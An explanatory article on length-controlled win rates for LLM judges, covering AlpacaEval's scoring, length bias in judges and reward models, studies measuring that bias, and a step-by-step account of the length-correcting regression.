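# Length-controlled win rates: adjusting LLM judge evaluations for answer length

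## Win rates, model judges and length as a trivial baseline

A length-controlled win rate is a score for a language model that corrects for the length of its answers. Developers often compare two chat models by giving both the same instructions and having a third language model, the LLM judge, pick the better answer to each. The share of comparisons that a model wins is its win rate. These judges tend to pick the longer answer, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one GPT-4 model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% just by asking it for as much detail as possible instead of for brevity. To correct for length, they proposed a regression that estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

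After any such correction, we still need to find out how much of the length effect remains in the corrected score and, more basically, whether the judge's verdicts contain any information about the answers that a word count would not give.

### How AlpacaEval computes a win rate

AlpacaEval, the benchmark for which Dubois and colleagues built their correction, is a cheap substitute for human raters. Its makers at Stanford chose its 805 instructions to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model. The model under evaluation and a reference model each answer every instruction. The reference model, called the "baseline" in AlpacaEval, has the same answers for every entry on the leaderboard. The judge then receives the instruction and the two answers, in random order because judges can also favour an answer for its position.

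According to the AlpacaEval documentation, the first version's judge, GPT-4, wrote out a ranking of the two answers, which the software turned into a win or a loss. Version 2.0 instead uses the probabilities that the judge model assigns to its possible outputs to calculate the probability that it prefers the evaluated model's answer. If the two answers are identical, each model gets half a win.

Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th instruction, $z_{m,i}$ for the evaluated model's answer, $z_{b,i}$ for the reference answer and $f$ for the judge's preference probability. The raw win rate is the plain average, as a percentage:

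$$\text{raw win rate}(m,b)=\frac{100}{805}\sum_{i=1}^{805} f(z_{m,i},\,z_{b,i},\,x_i)$$

With only three instructions and preference probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the raw win rate would be their average, 60%. The discrete win rate counts every probability above one half as a full win, so it would be two out of three, or 67%. AlpacaEval's software also prints the discrete win rate, and *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports both alongside the length-controlled win rate.

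Dubois and colleagues wanted any correction to keep two properties of the raw win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%. A win rate is meaningful only relative to the reference model and the judge. Alpaca 7B, the small model behind the original demo, won 26.5% of its comparisons in the first version of the benchmark, where the reference model was OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. In version 2.0, with a much stronger reference model and a new judge, it won 2.6%.

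### Reward models, the logistic function and log-odds

Some automatic evaluators score one answer at a time instead of comparing two. A reward model takes an instruction and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for better answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, then use its scores widely in training chat models. A reward model that favours long answers therefore trains other models to write at length, as well as distorting leaderboards.

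The scores have no unit, and only differences between them count. If answers A and B receive scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the usual model of preference (statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model) is

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps the difference between two scores to a probability between 0 and 1. The probability is one half when the difference is zero, close to 0 when the difference is large and negative, and close to 1 when it is large and positive. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

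The inverse of the logistic function gives the log-odds. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0, the difference of 1.1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.75. The odds are then 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, which is the score difference.

Statisticians like the log-odds scale because effects add up on it. An advantage of 0.5 in log-odds raises a contestant's chance of winning from 50% to 62%, but from 95% to only about 97%. A regression that adjusts for length estimates this kind of advantage. Its length slope is the amount by which the log-odds of winning rise per unit of length difference, which is the evaluated answer's length minus the reference answer's length on the same instruction.

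### Chatbot Arena and the human ranking

To check whether a judge ranks models as people would, researchers need a human ranking, and they have usually used the one from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to its website send an instruction to two anonymous models, read both responses and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo ratings also use the logistic function, but with a different scaling. On the standard chess scale, a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

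AlpacaEval exists because live votes are too slow and costly for a developer who wants to test a new model every few days. Dubois and colleagues check their ranking against the Arena's, but they treat the Arena's only as a "silver standard", since voters may go by surface features and miss, say, a factual error. When LMSYS, the organisation that ran the Arena, controlled for length and text formatting in *Does style matter?* (2024), the ranking changed. A judge could therefore agree closely with the Arena partly because both reward long answers.

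### What length alone can predict

A trivial baseline is a simple predictor that a more elaborate one must beat before its success counts as evidence of skill. For example, a forecaster who is right on nine days out of ten has shown little skill if nine days out of ten are dry, because always forecasting "dry" would have done as well. For LLM judges, the obvious trivial baseline is the rule that the longer answer wins.

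The AlpacaEval team measured how often various evaluators agreed with the majority preference of four crowd workers on about 650 pairs of answers. Always choosing the longer answer agreed 62.2% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random. A single crowd worker, checked against the other three, agreed 65.7% of the time, and the team's own GPT-4 judge agreed 69.2% of the time. Choosing by length alone therefore beats chance by 12.2 percentage points, compared with 19.2 for the GPT-4 judge.

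The length rule and the judge may be right on different pairs, and the overall percentages don't show how often they are right on the same ones, so they don't establish that about two thirds of the judge's skill is word-counting. When the team used each evaluator to rank nine models, the GPT-4 judge's order had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the human order (1 means that two rankings are identical), while the length rule reached only 0.27. Nine models are few, as the team warns, but a judge that followed only length could hardly have produced that gap.

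The human votes are a weak point in this test. The AlpacaEval team notes on the leaderboard's website that human annotations also show the length bias, and that it is unclear whether longer answers are more useful. If crowd workers reward length for its own sake, a judge can beat the trivial baseline on agreement with humans partly because it shares their preference for length. A comparison in which length cannot decide the outcome would help.

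Such a comparison is meant to measure the equal-length win rate, which is what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length and were otherwise unchanged. Nobody can observe this rate directly, because changing the length of a real answer also changes its content. Researchers estimate it in three main ways.

- **Regression** fits a formula for the judge's verdicts with the length difference as one input, then computes what the formula predicts when that difference is zero; AlpacaEval's version of this estimate is the length-controlled (LC) win rate.
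- **Stratification** sorts the comparisons into groups by length difference, takes the win rate within each group and averages the groups.
- **Matching** keeps only comparisons between answers of nearly the same length, or builds such pairs on purpose.

Each adjustment can fail in two ways. Residual length bias is the effect of length that remains in a score after the adjustment, so that a model still gains by padding its answers. Over-correction removes credit for real quality because that quality correlates with length. Suppose a student asks for a full derivation, and one model gives every step while the other gives only the result. The first answer is longer because it includes the steps the student asked for, so an adjustment that treats its whole advantage as a length effect removes credit the model earned. Adjusting more strongly to reduce residual bias tends to cause over-correction.

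### AlpacaEval in 2026

Updates to the AlpacaEval leaderboard have effectively stopped. AlpacaEval 2.0 arrived in version 0.5.0 of the software and the length correction in version 0.6, according to *Releases*, the change log of tatsu-lab, the Stanford group that maintains it. The package index piwheels, on its *alpaca-eval* page, dates those versions to January and March 2024. The best available source for the later history is *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page by the software vendor Klu, which dates the last leaderboard update to December 27, 2024, the same day version 0.6.6 of the package came out. The leaderboard includes no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. Its highest LC win rate, 86.46%, belongs to an entry designed to show that the benchmark can be gamed, and the best ordinary submission has 78.54%.

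The AlpacaEval leaderboard names GPT-4 Preview (11/06), an early release of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, as both the reference model and the judge for version 2.0. Its 805 reference answers are saved as text and can be reused indefinitely, but judging new answers requires running the model, which OpenAI has withdrawn. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists it as gpt-4-1106-preview, with two shutdown dates, March 26 and October 23, 2026. In the thread *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user pointed out the two dates and reported that the model was already gone from the API after the earlier one. Both dates had passed by November 2026, so a newcomer can no longer get a score from the original judge through OpenAI's standard service.

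LC win rates nevertheless remain in regular use among researchers who work on preference optimization, the training of a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) and *LSC-DPO* (2026) both make the LC win rate their primary AlpacaEval measure, the latter on the ground that this kind of training can lengthen a model's responses. The choice of column can decide which method looks better. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results from the original judge for two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

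| Training method | Average answer length | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (direct preference optimization), a standard method | 2,000 | 47.5% | 48.2% |
| UIDPO, the paper's own method | 1,825 | 44.8% | 49.0% |

On the raw win rate DPO leads by 2.7 points, and on the LC win rate UIDPO leads by 0.8.

Other papers use newer judges. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the GPT-4 Turbo reference answers but uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. It reports an LC win rate of 16.39% for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, about a third of the figure in the table above. The training also differed, so the change of judge may not explain the whole gap. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge and states that neither its raw nor its LC win rates are comparable with those on the public leaderboard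 or in other papers.

The same paper reports standard errors of up to 1.9 points for its raw win rates on 805 instructions. The software prints a standard error of at most 0.26 for the LC win rate, but that figure describes how well the regression fits and leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of instructions. Anyone who reads it as an ordinary margin of error will overestimate the evidence for small differences, such as the 0.8-point lead in the table.

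Some researchers instruct the judge about length instead of correcting the win rate. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) runs the 805 instructions with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, tells it not to favour an answer merely for being longer, and reports only the raw win rate. Such an instruction may not be enough. AlpacaEval's developers had already reworded their first judge's prompt to reduce the preference for longer answers, and the AlpacaEval documentation still lists that preference as a fundamental limitation of the benchmark.

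OpenAI also plans to shut down the replacement judges (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and the remaining versions of GPT-4o) on January 14, 2027.

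## How well length alone predicts verdicts

Anyone who replaces a retired AlpacaEval judge needs to know whether the new judge favours length as much as the old one did. "Length bias" can mean how often the judge picks the longer answer, how much more often it does so than people do, or how much its verdict shifts when someone deliberately lengthens or shortens an answer. A judge can show a large bias on one of these measures and none on another.

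Counting how often the longer answer wins is easy, but the longer answers in a sample may also be better. Comparing the judge's verdicts with people's verdicts accounts for this difference in quality, except where people also favor longer answers. Changing an answer's length comes closest to isolating the effect of length, provided the content stays the same.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), Hu, Song and colleagues collected data that separate the first two measures. They asked three models to answer AlpacaEval's instructions once briefly and once in detail, much as Dubois and colleagues did. A GPT-4 judge and 25 people from the technology industry then compared these answers with the usual reference answers.

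| Answers from | People: concise | People: detailed | Judge: concise | Judge: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.81% | 61.61% | 15.96% | 65.83% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.67% | 46.12% | 11.10% | 50.80% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 9.24% | 45.52% | 13.20% | 42.70% |

Going from concise to detailed answers raised GPT-4's win rate by about 51 points when people chose the winner and 50 when the judge did. So the judge responded to length no more strongly than people did, and for Qwen's answers it responded less. But Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found that GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer far more often than human labelers did on the deliberately misleading pairs of the LLMBar benchmark.

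### Testing whether a judge adds information

A direct test of whether a judge improves on a word count needs pairs of answers with human labels. We first predict the labels from length alone, then add the judge's score and see how much the prediction improves. For answers A and B, the two models are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{people prefer A})}{P(\text{people prefer B})}=\alpha d \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{P(\text{people prefer A})}{P(\text{people prefer B})}=\alpha d+\gamma s$$

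Here $d$ is the length of A minus the length of B, and $s$ is the judge's own log-odds in favour of A. For a reward model, $s$ is the difference between the two scores. If $\gamma$ is zero, the judge's score adds no predictive information beyond length. The improvement should be measured on pairs held out from the fit, since an extra term nearly always improves the fit on the pairs used to estimate it. It also helps to make the length term nonlinear. If the preference for length levels off, a straight line misses this, and the model may attribute to the judge's score an effect that is due only to length.

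The usual measure is log loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the answer people preferred. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.693. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs. A model that always gives the longer answer a 60% chance has a log loss of 0.673. Suppose the model also uses the verdicts of a judge that chooses the longer answer in 70 pairs, 50 of them correctly, and the shorter answer in 30 pairs, 20 of them correctly. The model then gives the longer answer a 71% chance when the judge chose it and a 33% chance when the judge didn't, and the log loss falls to 0.610.

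In plain accuracy, this judge gets 70 pairs right, and the rule that the longer answer wins gets 60. The judge agrees with the rule on the 70 pairs where it chose the longer answer, so its lead of ten comes entirely from the 30 pairs where it chose the shorter one (20 right minus 10 wrong). Any judge's lead over the rule must come from pairs like these. In AlpacaEval's test against crowd workers, the GPT-4 judge beat the length rule by seven points, and ties aside, that lead must come from pairs where it chose the shorter answer. A judge that hardly ever picks the shorter answer can't beat the rule by much, although its degree of confidence might still be informative.

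Xu and colleagues ran a related regression on LLMBar, but they started with the judge's score and then added length and formatting. This tests whether length can correct the judge, but it does not measure how much the judge improves on length alone.

### The length-only reward

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) give figures for a rougher version of the test on reward models in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models on three sets of preference data: WebGPT (answers to general questions, labeled by humans), Stack (technical answers, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogue, labeled automatically). They measured how often the preferred answer was the longer one, and how strongly reward correlated with length among eight answers to the same prompt.

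| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Its correlation with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after length balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after length balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The reward models beat the length rule by about 6, 10 and 17 points. But on WebGPT, where the labels favour longer answers only slightly, the reward still has a correlation of 0.72 with length, so the model relied on length much more than its training data justified. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how training progressed. The reward models' predictions stayed uncertain for most pairs and became confident mostly on pairs where the length rule worked. When a confident prediction was wrong, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher.

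Length balancing means discarding training pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer is preferred as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT the balanced model did barely better than chance, which suggests that it had learned little except length, although it also had fewer pairs to learn from. On Stack the balanced model kept an accuracy of 61.9% with almost no correlation with length, so it must have learned something else. Adding pairs that set a rejected answer against an answer to an unrelated prompt worked better, lowering the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 with no loss of accuracy.

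The better-known part of the paper is about what happens when a reward model trains a chat model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, here one called PPO, adjusts the chat model to score higher. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model it started as. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

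$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The reward is highest when answer $y$ has the target length $L$ and falls symmetrically as the answer gets shorter or longer. The target was 156 tokens (the word pieces that language models process) for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. All the chat models were versions of Llama 7B. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models compared the chat models' answers with those of the starting model on 500 prompts per dataset. The table shows the win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets.

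| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Trained with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Trained with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

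The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the improvement, so on these datasets the learned reward added little beyond length. Still, the simulated annotators responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the length-only model won 56% of its comparisons with 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers won 48% with 141. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty discourages repetition, so the model learns to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

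They also sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much of the rise in reward remained within a band. It was 2% for WebGPT, 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack. These are small models from 2023, so the result is of historical interest, but it is still a good reason to run a length-only control before crediting a reward model with an improvement.

### Reward models since then

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews the evidence from the first uses of RLHF in language models to the present and reports that reward models still track length independently of content. When Hu and colleagues gave ten common reward models GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers, all ten scored the detailed answers highest on average and the concise ones lowest. The detailed answers also contained more information, so the ordering doesn't show how much of the difference is due to length.

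Length has a less consistent effect on verdicts when correctness is held fixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) prepared three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a verbose version of the correct one averaging 477. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is verbose. None of the five reward models they tested did. An older one, based on the DeBERTa language model, did no better than chance when the correct answer was of ordinary length but often chose it when it was verbose. Several newer models, including some near the top of current leaderboards, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred the short incorrect answer to the verbose correct one.

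Fein and colleagues link this reversal to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a similar drawback in 2025 work by Bu and colleagues. Two ways of separating reward from length lowered the correlation between them, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer.

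### Rewriting answers to change only their length

The verbose answers in that mathematics test came from a language model told to expand the correct ones, and a rewriting model may change other things along the way. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to cancel many of these side effects, which is to rewrite twice. They had GPT-4o make an answer longer, or shorter, while changing nothing else, and then had it reverse the change. Instead of comparing the original with its rewrite, they compared the two rewrites. For an original answer $y$ that is short, the estimated effect of length is

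$$R(\text{longer rewrite of }y)-R(\text{shorter rewrite of that rewrite})$$

One example is a carelessly formatted forum answer about solid-state drives, which the reward model ArmoRM scored at 0.134. GPT-4o's longer rewrite scored 0.174, and its shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.163. Comparing the longer rewrite with the original would suggest that length added 0.040, but most of that gain remained after the shortening, probably because GPT-4o had also tidied the text. Comparing the two tidied versions gives a length effect of 0.010.

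Reber and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that rates film reviews as positive or negative. Length should hardly affect its ratings, so they roughly knew the right answer. They selected reviews so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. As they did so, the simple difference between average scores for long and short reviews grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

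On several leading reward models of the time, the plain comparison gave much larger length effects than double rewriting. Reber and colleagues conclude that the apparent length bias in rewards may be mostly an artefact of comparing long and short answers that also differ in other ways. A reward model's scores can correlate strongly with length even if changing length alone has only a weak effect on them.

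The method assumes that GPT-4o's rewrites have the same side effects whether they lengthen or shorten an answer, which is doubtful. Lengthening tends to add detail and shortening tends to remove it, so the method estimates the effect of length as GPT-4o changes it. Even if the average effect is small, a reward model may be unsafe to train against, because training can push a model toward the particular answers that score higher when they are longer.

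### Fifteen judges, and five more measurements

To study LLM judges without rewriting answers, Xu and colleagues assembled answers of known quality. Each answer contains a fixed number of statements, some true and some false, and its quality is the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. About half of the answers, chosen without regard to quality, also have clauses that sound authoritative but add no content. The judge compares every pair in a pool of 30 answers in both orders, giving 870 verdicts.

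The length coefficient in the table is the log-odds advantage of an elaborated answer over a terse one of equal quality. The last column is the share of the pool's five best answers that reached the top five when the researchers ranked answers by the judge's verdicts without correcting for length.

| Judge | Pools | Length coefficient | Best five found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | +1.78 | 50% |
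| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | +1.45 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | +1.32 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3 | +0.63 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | +0.44 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | +0.22 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | 100% |
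| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 12% |

The fitted coefficients imply that Llama 3.1 8B would choose the elaborated one of two equally good answers 86% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 51% and Claude Haiku 4.5 38%. The order of the judges is more reliable than these percentages, which depend partly on an assumption built into the fit. For example, GPT-4o-mini's coefficient implies 73%, but it chose the elaborated answer every time in a separate test where both answers had the same content. The samples are also small. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged only one pool each, so their low values show only that they had little bias on that pool. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B identified so few of the best answers that its negative coefficient isn't evidence of good judging.

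Because elaboration is unrelated to quality in these pools, choosing five answers by length would find only about one in six of the best five. Seven judges found all of them and even Llama found half, so their verdicts clearly depend on more than length. But spotting false statements is fairly easy for a strong model, and AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions may be a harder test.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five LLM judges on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and a neutral judge should call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. On 50 pairs, −0.12 is a margin of six verdicts, which is weak evidence that Claude favors shorter answers.

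Soumik also tested the judges on 25 pairs in which one answer had been cut off, and all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, this is good evidence that they don't simply favour short answers. The test is little help in judging the other three, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would have got every pair right.

Claude Sonnet 4 and both Gemini models had a much stronger preference for markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) than for length, with formatting scores between +0.68 and +0.76 on answers with identical content. If long answers also tend to have more formatting, a plain count of how often the longer answer wins will overstate the preference for length.

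Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred longer answers in Soumik's study and slightly preferred them in Xu and colleagues' single pool. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different scoring scales and added different text. Users can't safely infer a judge's length bias from its maker or general ability, so they have to measure it for each judge, preferably on the kind of answers they want to evaluate.

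### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues explain the preference for long answers by dividing an answer's quality into two parts. Desirability covers correctness, consistency, the absence of toxic language and other things that don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure as a conditional entropy, and it usually grows with length. For an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$, they assume

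$$Q(z\mid x)\propto D(z\mid x)+H(z\mid x)$$

where $Q$ is quality as the judge sees it, $D$ is desirability and $H$ is information mass. On this account a judge doesn't reward length as such, and longer answers win because they tend to contain more.

The first experiment kept the information mass of GPT-4's answers about the same and varied their desirability. One version was the original answer pasted three times, which added length but no new information, and it won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers that GPT-4 had made biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail did much worse than the originals, and answers written to be logical did better. The concise and detailed answers differed in information mass, and the win rate rose as information mass increased.

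The researchers also asked GPT-4 for answers within five ranges of length and compared them with AlpacaEval's reference answers, which average 364 words.

| Words requested | Average words | Information mass | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 363.6 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 414.4 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 434.8 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 447.5 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 456.3 | 67.0% |

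The win rate climbs steeply and then drops for the longest answers, although their information mass is the highest. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to lower desirability, such as poorer consistency. This may be right, but they define desirability as the probability that the judge accepts an answer, so almost any loss can be explained as low desirability after the fact. The experiments are good evidence that both content and length-related information matter, but they don't test whether the two simply add up, as they do in the formula.

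Xu and colleagues' results fit part of this account. GPT-4o-mini penalised answers padded with obvious filler, just as GPT-4 had rejected the tripled answer. But it rewarded authoritative-sounding clauses that contained no information, which is hard to explain if judges respond to information. Weaker judges, at least, seem to reward text that only looks informative.

Some of this preference probably comes from training. In the 14 preference datasets that Hu and colleagues examined, the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones, and a model trained on such data can learn length as a shortcut. Replacing human preferences with a checklist doesn't necessarily help. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of a checklist's weight went to criteria that require something to be present. Longer answers met more of those criteria, but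 not more of the criteria that require something to be absent.

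## The AlpacaEval regression, step by step

Dubois and colleagues try to remove the effect of length after the judging is done. They estimate the equal-length win rate, which is what AlpacaEval's win rate would be if the evaluated model's answers were as long as the reference model's.

Dubois and colleagues take their approach from causal inference. Replacing one model with another affects the judge's verdict directly, because the new answers are better or worse, and indirectly, because the new answers are longer or shorter and the judge responds to that. Length is then a mediator, a variable that carries part of an effect. They use a regression to estimate only the direct part, which statisticians call the controlled direct effect. This is the effect of changing the model while holding the mediator fixed, here at a length difference of zero.

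### The formula

For the $i$-th instruction, let $d_i$ be the length difference, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of these differences over the 805 instructions. The formula gives the probability $q_i$ that the judge prefers the answer of the evaluated model $m$ to that of the reference model $b$:

$$q_i=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{d_i}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_i}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

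The logistic function $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability, so each of the three terms is an advantage in log-odds. The model term is the evaluated model's general advantage over the reference model. If it is zero, the two models are evenly matched apart from the effects of length and the particular instruction.

The length term multiplies the length slope $\phi_{m,b}$ by a rescaled length difference. Dividing by $s$ measures the difference relative to the model's own usual spread, so 500 extra characters count as 1.7 if the standard deviation is 300 and as 0.5 if it is 1,000. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, then maps the result to the range from −1 to 1, so even extreme padding can't add more than $\phi_{m,b}$ to the log-odds. Tanh is nearly linear for small differences and levels off for large ones, with values of 0.46 at 0.5, 0.76 at 1 and 0.995 at 3. Dubois and colleagues chose it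 because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns.

The instruction term accounts for the reference model being better at some tasks than others. The difficulty $\gamma_i$ is negative if the reference answer is hard to beat, perhaps because the instruction is a coding task and the reference model codes well, and positive if the reference answer is easy to beat. The factor $\psi_m-\psi_b$ measures how closely the evaluated model's results follow this pattern. A value of 1 means they follow it fully, and 0 means it has no effect on them.

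Dubois and colleagues include this term to reduce noise, but it can also reduce bias in the estimated effect of length. If a model writes its longest answers to the instructions where the reference answer is hardest to beat, those answers will tend to lose. Without the instruction term, the regression would attribute those losses to length and underestimate how much the judge favors long answers.

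Swapping the two models turns a win rate of $w$ into $100-w$, as with the raw win rate. The model and instruction terms change sign because each contains a difference between the two models. The length term also changes sign, because the length difference changes sign, its standard deviation stays the same, and $\tanh(-t)=-\tanh(t)$. Since $\sigma(-t)=1-\sigma(t)$, every probability $q_i$ becomes $1-q_i$, and their average changes in the same way. For a model compared with itself, all three terms are zero and the win rate is 50%.

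### One case in numbers

Take a model with a model term of −0.4 and a length slope of 0.9, and leave out the instruction term. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer, the predicted probability of winning is

$$\sigma(-0.4+0.9\tanh 1)=\sigma(-0.4+0.685)=\sigma(0.285)=57.1\%$$

When the two answers are equally long, the length term is zero and the prediction is $\sigma(-0.4)=40.1\%$. When the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the judge picks it more than half the time, but in the formula this is only because of the length term. The table gives the same calculation for other length differences.

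| Length difference in standard deviations | Predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|
| −1 | 25.2% |
| 0 | 40.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.4% |
| 1 | 57.1% |
| 2 | 61.5% |
| 3 | 62.1% |

When the model's answers go from equal length to one standard deviation longer, the model gains 17 points. The next standard deviation adds about 4 points, and the one after that adds less than 1.

### Fitting the formula

A leaderboard with $M$ models and $N$ instructions has $MN$ verdicts. The formula has $3M+N$ unknowns, three for each model and one difficulty for each instruction. Every model is compared with the same reference model, so $\theta_b$ and $\psi_b$ can merge into the evaluated model's parameters. With 128 models and 805 instructions, there are 1,189 unknowns and 103,040 verdicts.

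Dubois and colleagues estimate these parameters in two stages. They first fit a joint regression over all models, with $\psi_m-\psi_b$ set to 1 so that an instruction's difficulty shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount. They then fix the 805 difficulties from this regression and, for each model separately, estimate the model term, length slope and instruction factor from that model's own 805 verdicts.

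Each model is fitted separately, so a new entry can't change the scores already on the leaderboard. The drawback is that the estimates of instruction difficulty become outdated. Dubois and colleagues accept that re-estimating them with each new model would be more accurate, but don't think this is worth constantly updating the leaderboard. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on preference training, still follows the official procedure, so its scores depend on difficulties estimated from earlier models. If newer models struggle with different instructions, the instruction term will remove less noise.

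Each fit minimises the cross-entropy, which extends log loss to verdicts that are themselves probabilities. With $f_i$ for the judge's preference probability on instruction $i$, it is

$$-\frac{1}{805}\sum_{i=1}^{805}\big[f_i\ln q_i+(1-f_i)\ln(1-q_i)\big]$$

To guard against overfitting, Dubois and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation and add an L2 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. Cross-validation splits the data into five parts, fits the formula on four and tests its predictions on the fifth, repeating until each part has been used for testing. It is usually used to choose the strength of the penalty. They also put a separate, weak penalty on the length slope to defend against cheating.

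### Setting the length term to zero

Once the fit is done, the length-controlled win rate needs no further verdicts. The calculation sets every length difference to zero and averages what is left:

$$\text{LC win rate}(m,b)=\frac{100}{805}\sum_{i=1}^{805}\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_i\big)$$

The average is over probabilities, and averaging the log-odds first can give a different result. With the earlier model term of −0.4, an instruction factor of 1 and three instructions whose difficulties are 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities are 64.6%, 40.1% and 19.8%. Their average is 41.5%, while the average log-odds of −0.4 correspond to 40.1%.

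Without penalties, the average of the predictions at the actual lengths would exactly equal the raw win rate, which is a general property of logistic regression with a free constant term. So apart from the effect of the penalties, the gap between the raw and LC win rates is the formula's estimate of how much the actual length differences contributed.

The AlpacaEval software can recompute LC win rates from saved verdicts without calling the judge, so researchers can still adjust old results even though OpenAI has withdrawn the judge that produced them.

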